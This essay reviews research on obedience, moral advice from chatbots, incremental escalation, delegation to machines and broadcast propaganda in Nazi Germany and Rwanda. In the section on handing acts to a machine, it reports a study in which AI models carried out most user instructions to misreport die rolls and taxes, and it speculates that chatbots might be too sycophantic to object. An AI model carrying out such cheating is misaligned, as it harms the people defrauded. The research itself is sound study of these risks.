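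Researchers disagree about what the same interviews show. Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to conversations that the experimenter had secretly recorded with 91 participants right after their sessions. Of the 46 who had obeyed to the end, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. *Engaged followership and toxic science* counts this as support for the theory, while The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the interviews gave little evidence for it. Only about a quarter of the obedient participants gave this reason, but people don't always mention their real reasons unprompted.

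People may also obey simply because it is embarrassing to defy someone in charge to his face. They know that others will think badly of them for making a scene, so they press the next switch. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* includes this among the explanations psychologists have proposed.

A recent analysis of the recordings makes it harder to believe that people kept giving shocks out of devotion to science. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 full sessions and checked whether the teachers ran the memory test properly. For each shock, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that none of the obedient participants followed this procedure correctly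 throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of the sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. People who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

Rule-breaking rose as the learner's protests grew, and those who refused had left before the end, which may explain part of that gap. Still, someone who cared about the memory experiment would presumably want the learner to hear the questions. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter in a way coerced participants by saying nothing while the procedure broke down. We can't tell from the tapes whether they are right, because anxious people also rush and forget things.

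These explanations are compatible, and different participants may have had different reasons. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026) linked refusal to several factors, including how responsible people felt and their attitudes to authority, and concluded that identification with the experimenter was not enough to explain refusal.

### Did they believe in the shocks?

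All these explanations assume that the participants thought they were hurting someone. Milgram was confident that nearly all of them did. When he asked the men in his first version how painful the last shocks had been, the average answer was 13.42 out of 14.

Critics who went through Milgram's archive were less sure of the usual lesson, that most people will hurt someone if an authority tells them to. Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, concluded that only about half of the participants fully believed in the set-up, and that two-thirds of those believers disobeyed. In the recorded interviews, according to PsyPost (2019), most of the obedient participants said they continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed. If this is right, the experiments may show that most people defy an authority when they are convinced that a victim is suffering.

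In a reply in Scientific American, researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data pointed out that the overwhelming majority of participants told him afterwards that they had believed the shocks were real. They also asked why people would tremble and sweat over shocks they knew were fake. The distress is hard to dismiss. The participants' statements are weaker evidence for either side, because a man who has just pressed the last switch has an obvious motive to say he never thought it was dangerous.

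The two sides may also be talking about different beliefs. A participant could think that the shocks were real and painful but would not seriously injure anyone. The experimenter said at the start that they would cause "no permanent tissue damage", and repeated it if anyone worried. Some of the apparent obedience could therefore have been misplaced trust in an expert's assurance that it was all right to continue. This matters for AI because a chatbot is in a much better position to give assurances than orders.

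### Obeying a robot

More recent versions of the experiment stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to spare the participants. Smith (2017) reported in *New Milgram replication in Poland* that 90% of people there were willing to press the highest switch. Petrova (2026) reported in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that people in another replication obeyed a woman as readily as a man. If obedience depends more on the role than on the person filling it, perhaps a machine could fill it too.

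In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested this by having a humanoid robot instruct 20 people and a professor instruct another 20. According to Science in Poland, 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

The match is striking, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The shocks also went no higher than 150 volts, and almost everyone obeyed the professor up to that level, which left little room for a difference to appear. And the robot stood in a university laboratory where human researchers had set up the experiment, so people may have been obeying the university rather than the robot.

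People are less likely to obey a robot than a human when the work is merely boring. In a 2025 study at SWPS University in Poland, participants changed the extensions of computer files while either a person or a Pepper robot prompted them whenever they paused. The researchers classed 75% of those supervised by a person as obedient, against 63% of those supervised by the robot. Participants also worked more slowly for the robot, taking 82 seconds per file instead of 23. In earlier Canadian experiments with a similar task, 86% of participants kept going until time ran out when a human was in charge, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot was.

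People grant machines some authority, though probably less than they grant a person in the same role. The size of the gap seems to depend on the task. All these machines were physically present and gave people instructions, which is not how most people encounter AI.

### Taking moral advice from a language model

Psychologists at Kent and Oxford studied a situation closer to ordinary use, asking people in Britain about everyday dilemmas (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*). In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider running from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

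In their first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas before answering. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read unselfish advice, by more than a tenth of the scale. Who participants thought had written the advice made no detectable difference to its effect. Yet they rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish.

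What people say about trusting AI may therefore be a poor guide to its influence on them. In the second study, 490 participants first put their own questions to a model called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant, and participants gave it very low ratings. Both groups then saw the same sensible advice about a dilemma they had answered earlier. Those who had used the useless version said they were less willing to follow its advice, but both groups changed their answers, and the researchers detected no difference in how far they moved.

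This could mean that people ignored the source and weighed the reasons, which would be reassuring. In the third study, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it, another read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that fortune-telling squirrels approved of selling the laptop for more.

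Advice with good reasons influenced people no more than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about eight points towards selfishness. Absurd reasons moved answers about seven points the other way, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether the advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

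I don't think the third study quite establishes deference, though it is a plausible reading. The restated dilemma reminded people that the laptop would sell for $300 online, and they could see the appeal of that without help. A recommendation without an argument might have worked by prompting them to think again about a reason they already had. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from being asked again.

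The effects were also modest. In the third study, the average answer after selfish advice was still on the unselfish side of the scale, whether the advice came with good reasons or none. The dilemma involving an uncle was hypothetical, and breaking a promise over a laptop is far less serious than persecuting someone. These experiments show that a model can nudge private judgement on questions where decent people might disagree. They don't show that it could talk people out of a conviction that torture is wrong. Other experiments, in which researchers instruct chatbots to change people's moral views, come closer to testing that.

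### Who goes to a chatbot for moral guidance

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans in total, in which people who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The correlations were moderate (0.31 and 0.33), and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics. This may seem surprising, since religious people have scripture and clergy to consult, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle.

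Most of the link seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious participants also consulted other non-religious sources more, and this accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the connection the researchers could trace through the traits they measured. Most of the rest ran through a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions. This belief is more worrying, but the evidence for its role is weaker. In the second survey, religious practice no longer clearly predicted the belief once the researchers controlled for age, politics and the other background factors.

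The surveys can't show that religion causes any of this, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that people follow the advice they get. People who ask a chatbot as well as their priest, their sister and a friend are in a fairly good position to notice if the chatbot says something monstrous. They would be more vulnerable if the chatbot replaced the others. In a survey that the Barna Group ran with a faith-technology company, 40% of younger adults rated AI advice as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots*. That result doesn't show that they have stopped consulting pastors.

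### How far the comparison with Milgram holds

A chatbot lacks most of what made Milgram's experimenter effective. It isn't in the room, it usually gives no orders, and the user can close the chat without embarrassing anyone. Milgram's participants mostly stopped obeying once the experimenter left or gave no orders. If people obeyed mainly to avoid an awkward confrontation, a chatbot should have very little power over them.

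But some of the things that helped Milgram's participants refuse are missing too. Someone who asks a chatbot in private whether to report a neighbour to the police has no fellow teacher beside them who refuses, and the neighbour isn't there to protest. There is no second authority unless the user looks for one, and another chatbot may well give the same answer. Chatbots are also rarely rude, which might make them harder to refuse. Kaposi writes in *'Please continue'* that participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude.

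The rival explanations of obedience lead to different predictions about chatbots. If engaged followership is right, a chatbot would have most influence over people who already share the cause it seems to serve, and might do little to convert anyone else. If people obey because they can hand over responsibility, they would only need to feel that the chatbot had approved the act. The experiments on moral advice didn't test either explanation, because participants had no cause to serve and weren't going to be held responsible for anything.

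Users' freedom to choose can also either limit a chatbot's influence or add to it. Milgram's volunteers came for a memory test, and the experimenter pressed them to hurt someone. A chatbot user picks the question and can ignore the answer, which makes coercion unlikely. But users can also return every day to a chatbot they find agreeable, whereas each of Milgram's participants spent about an hour in the experiment. It is unclear whether a shift of a few points on a slider would grow with repetition or wear off between conversations.

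The comparison is much closer when an institution backs the machine with its own power. A warehouse worker who ignores a scheduling program may lose pay, and a clerk who overrules a system that flags people for investigation may have to justify it to a manager. In these cases the program passes on an order that the employer or the state can enforce. Unlike a participant in an experiment, who can argue with the experimenter, the clerk may also have no one to argue with when the order arrives.

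## Incremental escalation and moral disengagement

Milgram asked volunteers to give a stranger shocks that increased in 15-volt steps. Those who reached the last switch, at 450 volts, had already pressed the one for 435. Milgram apparently never asked anyone to start at 450 volts, so his results can't show how much the small steps contributed to obedience.

Incremental escalation is movement towards serious harm through small steps. How far it goes depends on what people compare each step with. Suppose someone refuses any act that seems more than some amount d worse than their point of comparison. If they compare each act with where they started, they stop once the total change exceeds d. If they compare it with the last thing they did, they accept every step no larger than d, and after n steps they may have moved as far as n × d.

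Incremental escalation makes a difference only to people who would accept the final act after earlier, milder ones but refuse it as a first request. A series of worsening acts doesn't prove that this happened, because some people would have agreed to the final act at the outset. A good test therefore has to compare how often people accept the final act after the earlier steps with how often they accept it as a first request.

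### Commitment and a moving baseline

Someone who has agreed to a small request may start to see themselves as a person who does such things. They may also feel that refusing the next request would mean admitting they were wrong to agree to the first. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked people in California to display a large safe-driving sign. According to an article from the publisher Macmillan Learning, fewer than 20% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of people the researchers had earlier asked to display a small one.

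The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency of people who agree to a small request to become more willing to agree to a larger one. In a famous California experiment, first asking people to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to a larger request for a different cause to 47%, so loyalty to one cause can't be the whole explanation. The effect is usually much smaller than in this experiment, and Jerry Burger's 1999 review also found that a first request sometimes makes people less willing to agree to a second. The California experiment also didn't test whether people would agree to do something cruel.

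Cognitive dissonance theory offers a reason why commitment might change private judgement as well as conduct. In this theory, people who act against their own views feel uncomfortable and change the view to relieve the discomfort. People who acted freely should therefore change more than those who had little choice, because they can't blame anyone else. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. Their attitudes differed from those of people who wrote a neutral essay, but having a free choice made no significant difference.

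Arguing for something may therefore move people towards it, though perhaps because they find their own arguments persuasive and not because they need to justify themselves. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) cautions against reading more into the result, since the researchers tested a single experimental method and could not have refuted the whole theory.

A moving baseline is a different mechanism, closer to the definition of escalation. People judge a new act by what they have recently accepted, so each exception they accept becomes the standard for the next. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had 76 people check estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies. Each jar held about $10. For half the checkers, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The other half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump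 to $14. Checkers earned more by approving high estimates but risked a $5 fine.

Over the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated figures, the first group approved 52% of them and the second group 24%. In another experiment, with 74 people, the rates were 43% and 12%.

People may still judge by a moving baseline, but these results, though directly relevant, are now weak evidence that they do. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that the replication did not confirm the original results. "I have lost faith in the paper's claims," he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he did not have the raw data.

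### Getting used to it

Habituation means reacting less strongly to something each time it happens. A person who feels guilty about a first lie may feel nothing at the fiftieth. In a brain-imaging experiment at University College London in 2016, 55 people advised a partner on how much money was in a jar. When exaggerating paid them at the partner's expense, their exaggerations grew over 60 rounds. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the partner did not grow.

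The scans showed that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded less and less to dishonesty. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, take this as consistent with people gradually disengaging their moral standards. This evidence is indirect because the scans measured a signal in the amygdala, not guilt.

Reeck and Ariely looked for the point at which people stop being honest altogether. They showed 36 students patterns of dots and asked which side of a line had more. Answering "left" paid half a cent and "right" paid five cents, whether or not the answer was correct. By the end, 19 of the students (52.8%) were answering "right" every time. They started doing so after 41 trials on average, but one started on the third trial and another on the 89th. These students also answered faster from then on, which Reeck and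 Ariely interpret as a sign that they had stopped deliberating, but pressing the same button repeatedly may also just be quicker.

Dan Ariely also worked on the brain-imaging experiment, so the two findings are not fully independent. *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, by other researchers, reports a slight trend in the opposite direction, toward less lying over the course of an exploratory experiment. The paper suggests that the method of payment may explain the difference. The London experiment paid people for one round picked at random, while this one paid for every correct trial.

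Working with others may matter as well as repetition. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that people told more lies when working together than alone, and that more of them became dishonest as the collaboration continued. This increase over time could equally be habituation or conformity.

### Small steps against one leap

People whose dishonesty grows with repetition might have told the larger lie at the start. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh and colleagues, came closer to testing this. Participants solved problems for money over three rounds. One group could cheat in every round, and the other only in the last. According to Big Think, half of the first group cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last, compared with about 30% of the second group in the last round. Before the last round, the first group also made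 more excuses for cheating, which statistically accounted for some of the difference in cheating.

But only the people in the first group had practice at cheating, so the experiment may show the effect of having cheated before, whatever the size of the steps.

Experiments on bribery gave the opposite result. In all four studies in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), people were more likely to pay a severe bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they had already engaged in minor corruption. The payoffs were the same either way. Vice quotes the paper's estimate that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher without the earlier minor corruption. At that ratio, if 20% of people paid a severe bribe after minor corruption, about 55% would pay one when the chance came suddenly.

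The psychologist Nils Köbis, who led these studies, offered an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. He suggested that people who face several decisions in quick succession may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly and would rather take the whole benefit at once.

Small steps may work mainly when people can tell themselves that nothing wrong has happened yet. Even a small bribe is recognisably a bribe, so it might make them wary. The experiments were not designed to test this, and they all involved modest sums of money. We can't infer from them whether somebody who signs a petition against a minority is more likely to attack one of its members a year later.

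### How people switch off their own standards

The excuses that Welsh and colleagues measured are examples of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, the ways people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do. Bandura listed eight of these. People can present harm as serving a worthy cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can pass responsibility to whoever gave the order, or spread it across a group so that nobody feels responsible. They can ignore or play down the damage. They can regard the victims as less than human, or blame them for the harm.

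None of these mechanisms of moral disengagement requires people to stop believing that cruelty is wrong. A man who calls a deportation a "resettlement" can still be horrified by cruelty. Disengagement resembles the change in German medicine in this respect, since doctors still recognized duties to patients but narrowed the group of people they owed them to.

Bandura also thought that disengagement could be gradual. As Reeck and Ariely summarise his argument, people reproach themselves less each time they do something wrong, so they can go further, until acts they once found unacceptable become routine. Bandura was mainly trying to explain how ordinary, considerate people become cruel, so the laboratory work on pennies and dots is a rather distant test of his argument.

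Ervin Staub's *The Roots of Evil* (1989) applies similar ideas to whole societies, comparing the Holocaust with mass killings in Turkey, Cambodia and Argentina. In Staub's account, hard times lead people to look for someone to blame and for an ideology that promises a better future. Some of them begin to exclude or mistreat a group. They then devalue its members further to justify the harm they have done, which makes worse harm possible. Laws and institutions change too, so each new measure starts from a harsher position. Staub calls this process a continuum of destruction.

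Bystanders play an important part in Staub's account. If neighbours, churches and foreign governments do nothing after an early step, the perpetrators take their silence as approval. The bystanders change too, because people who watch suffering without helping find it more comfortable to believe the victims deserve it. The account therefore connects private judgement with the perceived norm, which most of the laboratory experiments leave out. It also holds that early protest has a large effect, much as the two teachers' refusal to continue did in Milgram's laboratory.

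However, Staub chose cases that ended in mass violence, and hindsight makes the path to that violence seem steadier than it was. Denmark and many American states passed sterilisation laws before Germany did but did not go on to murder their patients. To know how dangerous an early step is, we would also have to count the societies that took it and stopped.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of German policemen mostly from Hamburg, has become the standard case in arguments about how quickly people can become killers. The historian Christopher Browning told the Psychiatry & Psychotherapy Podcast that its men were draftees in their late thirties to mid-forties, with little training or ideological indoctrination. The share who belonged to the Nazi Party was not much different from that in the general population.

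In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. The policemen were to send the men of working age to a camp and shoot the women, children and elderly people on the spot. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Browning's *Ordinary Men*, the commander, Major Trapp, first offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the battalion's nearly 500 men accepted.

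Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers, so others must have found a way out after the original dozen did. For some, then, the first killings made the next ones harder, the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect.

Browning relied on 1960s interrogations of the men and put most weight on obedience and peer pressure. Stepping out meant leaving the shooting to one's comrades and looking weak. According to Illinois State University's report of a talk he gave, those who refused accepted looking weak because it let them avoid shooting without criticising their comrades or the regime. Many of the men were shaken after Józefów, but Browning also describes how killing became easier as it became routine, and how officers later arranged the work so that fewer of the men had to shoot people face to face. He considers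 careerism, indoctrination and the brutality of war as well, and thinks none of the usual explanations applies without qualification.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded instead that the men killed because they thought it right. In his view, German culture had long contained an antisemitic belief that Jews were a danger to be eliminated, and the Nazi state gave people who already held this belief the opportunity to act on it. He argued that peer pressure doesn't explain the policemen's gratuitous cruelty or why some posed for photographs with their victims. He attributed the men's distress at Józefów to disgust at the blood, not moral doubt.

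The two explanations differ on how long people must be prepared before their conduct can change. If Goldhagen is right, conduct can change overnight, but only where long-standing hatred has already led people to privately approve of the killing. A new source of influence might quickly get people to act on that hatred, but could not create it as quickly. If Browning is right, the preparation can be much shorter, since men without any special hatred may start killing on the first morning and get used to it over the following weeks. Such a change could then happen in many more places.

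Both accounts fit the events of the first day, at Józefów. What followed fits Browning's somewhat better, because convinced killers would have had less to get used to. But the evidence on this point is poor, because men under criminal investigation had good reason to play down their antisemitism and describe themselves as reluctant. Goldhagen therefore discounted testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this rule removed most of the evidence that could have counted against Goldhagen's thesis. Both explanations can also be partly true, if peer pressure mattered more for some men and hatred for others.

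Most of these men moved to killing abruptly rather than by small steps. Some had guarded deportation trains, but shooting children was far more extreme. The gradual escalation had mostly taken place in the society around them, through nine years of laws and violence that removed Jews from public life. Escalation of this kind changes what a society regards as normal, but an individual can still go from ordinary police work to murder in a morning.

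### Handing the act to a machine

Passing responsibility to others is the disengagement mechanism with the most direct evidence from studies of AI. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked 597 people to report ten rolls of a die, paying from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it, and the study compared the percentages who were honest throughout.

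| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who delegated. Cheating rose as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial to profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two" and can let the machine work out how to make a profit.

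The machine was not the whole cause. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they requested more cheating from an AI model than from another person. In a similar tax experiment, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small difference. The experiments also don't directly show that people felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers.

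The larger difference was that AI agents obeyed instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Adding a rule against misreporting reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective rule was a strongly worded ban on the specific act, attached to the user's own instructions.

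Delegating to machines could make serious harm easier even if it has no effect on anyone's conscience. A superior who wants something cruel done normally needs subordinates, some of whom may refuse, delay or tell others. If a machine does the work, subordinates have no chance to do so. But misreporting a die roll for a few cents is far less serious than persecution, and a model that will misreport die rolls might still refuse to list people to arrest.

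Delegating a task can also change how others judge the person who delegates it. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could raise or cut the pay of someone responsible for a task that affected them. After a bad outcome, they were more generous if that person's machine had caused it than if the person had. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to another human. With about 75 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. If onlookers generally blame people less for what their machines do, delegating to a machine weakens the social penalty for breaking a norm.

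### What would show an AI system producing escalation

Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty in a single sitting, without a progression from smaller to larger wrongs. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) discusses their work but models a population whose make-up changes while each person's preferences stay fixed within an interaction. The paper distinguishes this from the erosion of one person's moral preferences, which would be the process relevant to incremental escalation.

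To show that an AI system produces escalation, researchers would need an act that most people refuse when a chatbot proposes it outright. They would then randomly assign other people to a series of smaller proposals leading up to the same act, with as much time and conversation as the first group had. If 10% accepted the act outright and 40% accepted it after the steps, the steps would account for the 30-percentage-point difference. A third group would need to go through the same steps with a person or a fixed script, because otherwise the result might show only that small steps work regardless of who suggests them.

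The moral-advice experiments by Landes and colleagues didn't do this either, since they gave advice on separate dilemmas rather than an escalating series. Another team may have run such a test, but these experiments don't answer the question. A chatbot might make escalation easier because it can adjust the size of each step to the user's last answer, doesn't get tired, and could be too sycophantic to object.

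Records of real conversations can't easily replace an experiment. Suppose a user's questions to a chatbot grow steadily more hostile to some group over six months. The chatbot may have led the user there, or the user may have been heading that way already and told the chatbot more each week. The same problem affects claims that video recommendations lead viewers to extremes.

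## What broadcast propaganda did in Germany and Rwanda

It has been hard to say how much radio helped the Nazis, because people who listen to hateful broadcasts may already have hated the group being attacked. Records of chatbot conversations have the same problem. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the party could not have taken power, or used it as it had, without radio. But he was praising his own work, and some historians think propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise.

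Economists partly get around the problem by comparing towns with good and poor reception of a station. A radio signal weakens with distance and behind hills, so one town may get a clear signal while a similar town nearby gets mostly noise. Researchers can calculate the signal strength in each town from the transmitter's position and power and the terrain. If the towns are otherwise alike, a later difference in people's behavior is evidence of the broadcasts' effect.

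But the towns may differ in other ways. Engineers put transmitters where they will reach many listeners, usually near cities, and city people may vote differently for reasons unrelated to radio. Researchers therefore adjust for factors such as population and distance to the nearest city. They also run placebo tests, which check whether radio appears to have an effect where it can't have had one, such as on elections held before the stations broadcast any politics.

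### German radio changes hands

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) had a further advantage, because the content of German radio changed twice in four years. In the late 1920s the stations broadcast concerts, lectures and weather reports and avoided politics. In 1929 the democratic Weimar government began to use radio against the far right, and until 1933 Nazis hardly ever got on the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

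The researchers compared the change in the Nazi vote from one election to the next across more than 900 districts. In simplified form, they estimated

change in Nazi vote share = a + b × R + other features of the district

where R is the percentage of households one would expect to have a radio subscription, given the signal. In 1928, before the broadcasts became political, reception made no detectable difference to the Nazi vote. For 1930, b was −0.217, so the Nazis gained about two percentage points less where R was ten points higher. For March 1933, b was +0.128. Multiplying b by the average value of R (18.76 in 1930 and 22.83 in 1933) gives a loss of 4.1 points in the first election and a gain of 2.9 points in the second.

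| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Hitler's government | 43.9% | 41.0% |

A lasting difference between districts with good and bad reception couldn't have held the Nazis back near transmitters in 1930 and then helped them there in 1933. The change in who controlled the broadcasts could explain both effects, and it is hard to think of much else that could.

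The effects were modest, though. The Nazis gained almost 11 percentage points between November 1932 and March 1933, and radio accounts for about a quarter of that. In the same weeks the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and there were violent attacks on Social Democratic meetings. Radio had also failed to stop the Nazis when a democratic government controlled it. Their vote share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while their opponents had nearly all the airtime.

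Goebbels was wrong about how the party took power, since Hitler became chancellor before the Nazis controlled any radio stations. His claim about how they used power is more plausible. Their predecessors had made broadcasting easier to control by putting the regional companies under the Interior Ministry in 1932.

The democratic campaign of 1930 seems to have persuaded a larger share of its listeners than the Nazi campaign of 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that the democratic campaign changed the behaviour of 36.8% of its audience, compared with 9.8% for the Nazi one. They warn against comparing the figures too directly, because it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazis also had less time, and aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

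Broadcasts had a larger effect on party membership. In 1932 reception made no detectable difference to the number of new members, but the researchers attribute 58% of those who joined in the first months of Nazi control to radio. Unlike a vote, membership isn't secret. As with the doctors who joined, it could reflect self-interest as well as belief, since the radio had made it clear who was now in charge.

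### Prejudice and backlash

The Nazis had millions of cheap radios built, and by 1938 about 65% of households owned a set. To measure the effect of Nazi broadcasts, Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, and the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942. They treat these early deportations as an indirect measure of local hostility because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a non-Jewish neighbour.

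Cities where the signal was one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities) had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. The researchers found no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, possibly because party officials organised those attacks and carried out most of them, so they needed few volunteers.

These averages combine cities where radio had very different effects. During the Black Death, people in many German cities murdered their Jewish neighbours. Nearly six hundred years later, radio's effect in those cities was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

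This backlash helps to separate two ways propaganda can work. It can persuade listeners that Jews are dangerous, or it can coordinate people who already think so by telling them that many others agree and that nobody will punish them. Coordination needs no change in private judgement. It might embolden the antisemites in a tolerant city, but it shouldn't make that city less hostile than it would have been without radio. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from persuasion, both towards antisemitism and away from it. Listeners who knew the broadcasts were false presumably thought worse of the regime, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

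However, a medieval massacre is a very indirect measure of what people believed in 1937. The study also measured prejudice by the 1924 vote for an antisemitic party, and in the quarter of places where that vote was lowest, radio mostly had no effect. So there is good evidence that broadcasts had more effect where prejudice was already common, but weaker evidence that they caused a backlash elsewhere, and the argument for persuasion depends on that backlash.

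### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda, the Hutu majority had ruled since independence in 1962, and the Tutsi made up about a tenth of the population. A Tutsi-led rebel army invaded from Uganda in 1990. In July 1993, Hutu hardliners with close ties to the government founded the station RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), which drew a large audience with popular music, phone-ins and gossip. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane, and extremists seized power within days. The extremists and their followers had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi by the time the rebels defeated them in July.

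RTLM's presenters called the Tutsi cockroaches and told listeners to exterminate them. They also made it clear that the new government wanted the killing and would not punish anyone for it, and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. That threat was real, because militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutu.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's many hills to compare villages with good and bad radio reception. A hill between a village and the transmitter can block the signal, while a neighbouring village with a clear line of sight receives it. The study covered 1,065 villages and compared those within the same commune, a small administrative district. Villages with good and bad reception did not differ detectably in population or in distance from roads and towns. This is closer to a natural experiment than the German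 study, where the land was too flat for hills alone to create much variation in reception.

To measure participation, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 in all. The estimated equation was roughly

log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of the village with reception) + other features of the village

With β at about 0.48, full reception multiplies the number of people prosecuted by e^0.48, or about 1.62, compared with no reception. Most villages were far from full reception, and a typical difference in reception between villages raised participation by 12 to 13%.

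Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of the violence, since villages where nearly all the Tutsi died had few witnesses left. But a household survey of deaths among respondents' children gave similar results. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect on violence. RTLM's content therefore seems to have mattered, not just access to radio.

From these results, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many fewer people would have taken part without RTLM.

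| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,300 | 22,400 | 29.0% |
| Individuals outside such groups | 432,600 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,800 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

The total is often rounded to 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the violence, which makes it sound more exact than it is. Its standard deviation is about 21,000, so the data are compatible with any total from 8,000 to 93,000.

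### Violence in villages that couldn't hear the station

Reception in one village also raised militia violence in other villages up to ten kilometres away. Of the 22,400 militia members attributed to RTLM, about 6,000 are attributed to reception in their own village and about 16,000 to reception in nearby villages. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover for individual violence, so over the whole genocide the direct effect of reception was still about twice as large as the spillover.

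People in a village behind a hill couldn't hear the broadcasts, so somebody must have brought the message or the violence to them. Militia members who had listened may have crossed the hill to attack and recruited local men there. One killer described the enthusiasm of such outsiders as "the toughest pressure the organization put on us". Joining may also have looked safer and more normal once a large group was already taking part in the killing, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. Both are forms of coordination that could draw in people whose opinion of the Tutsi had not changed.

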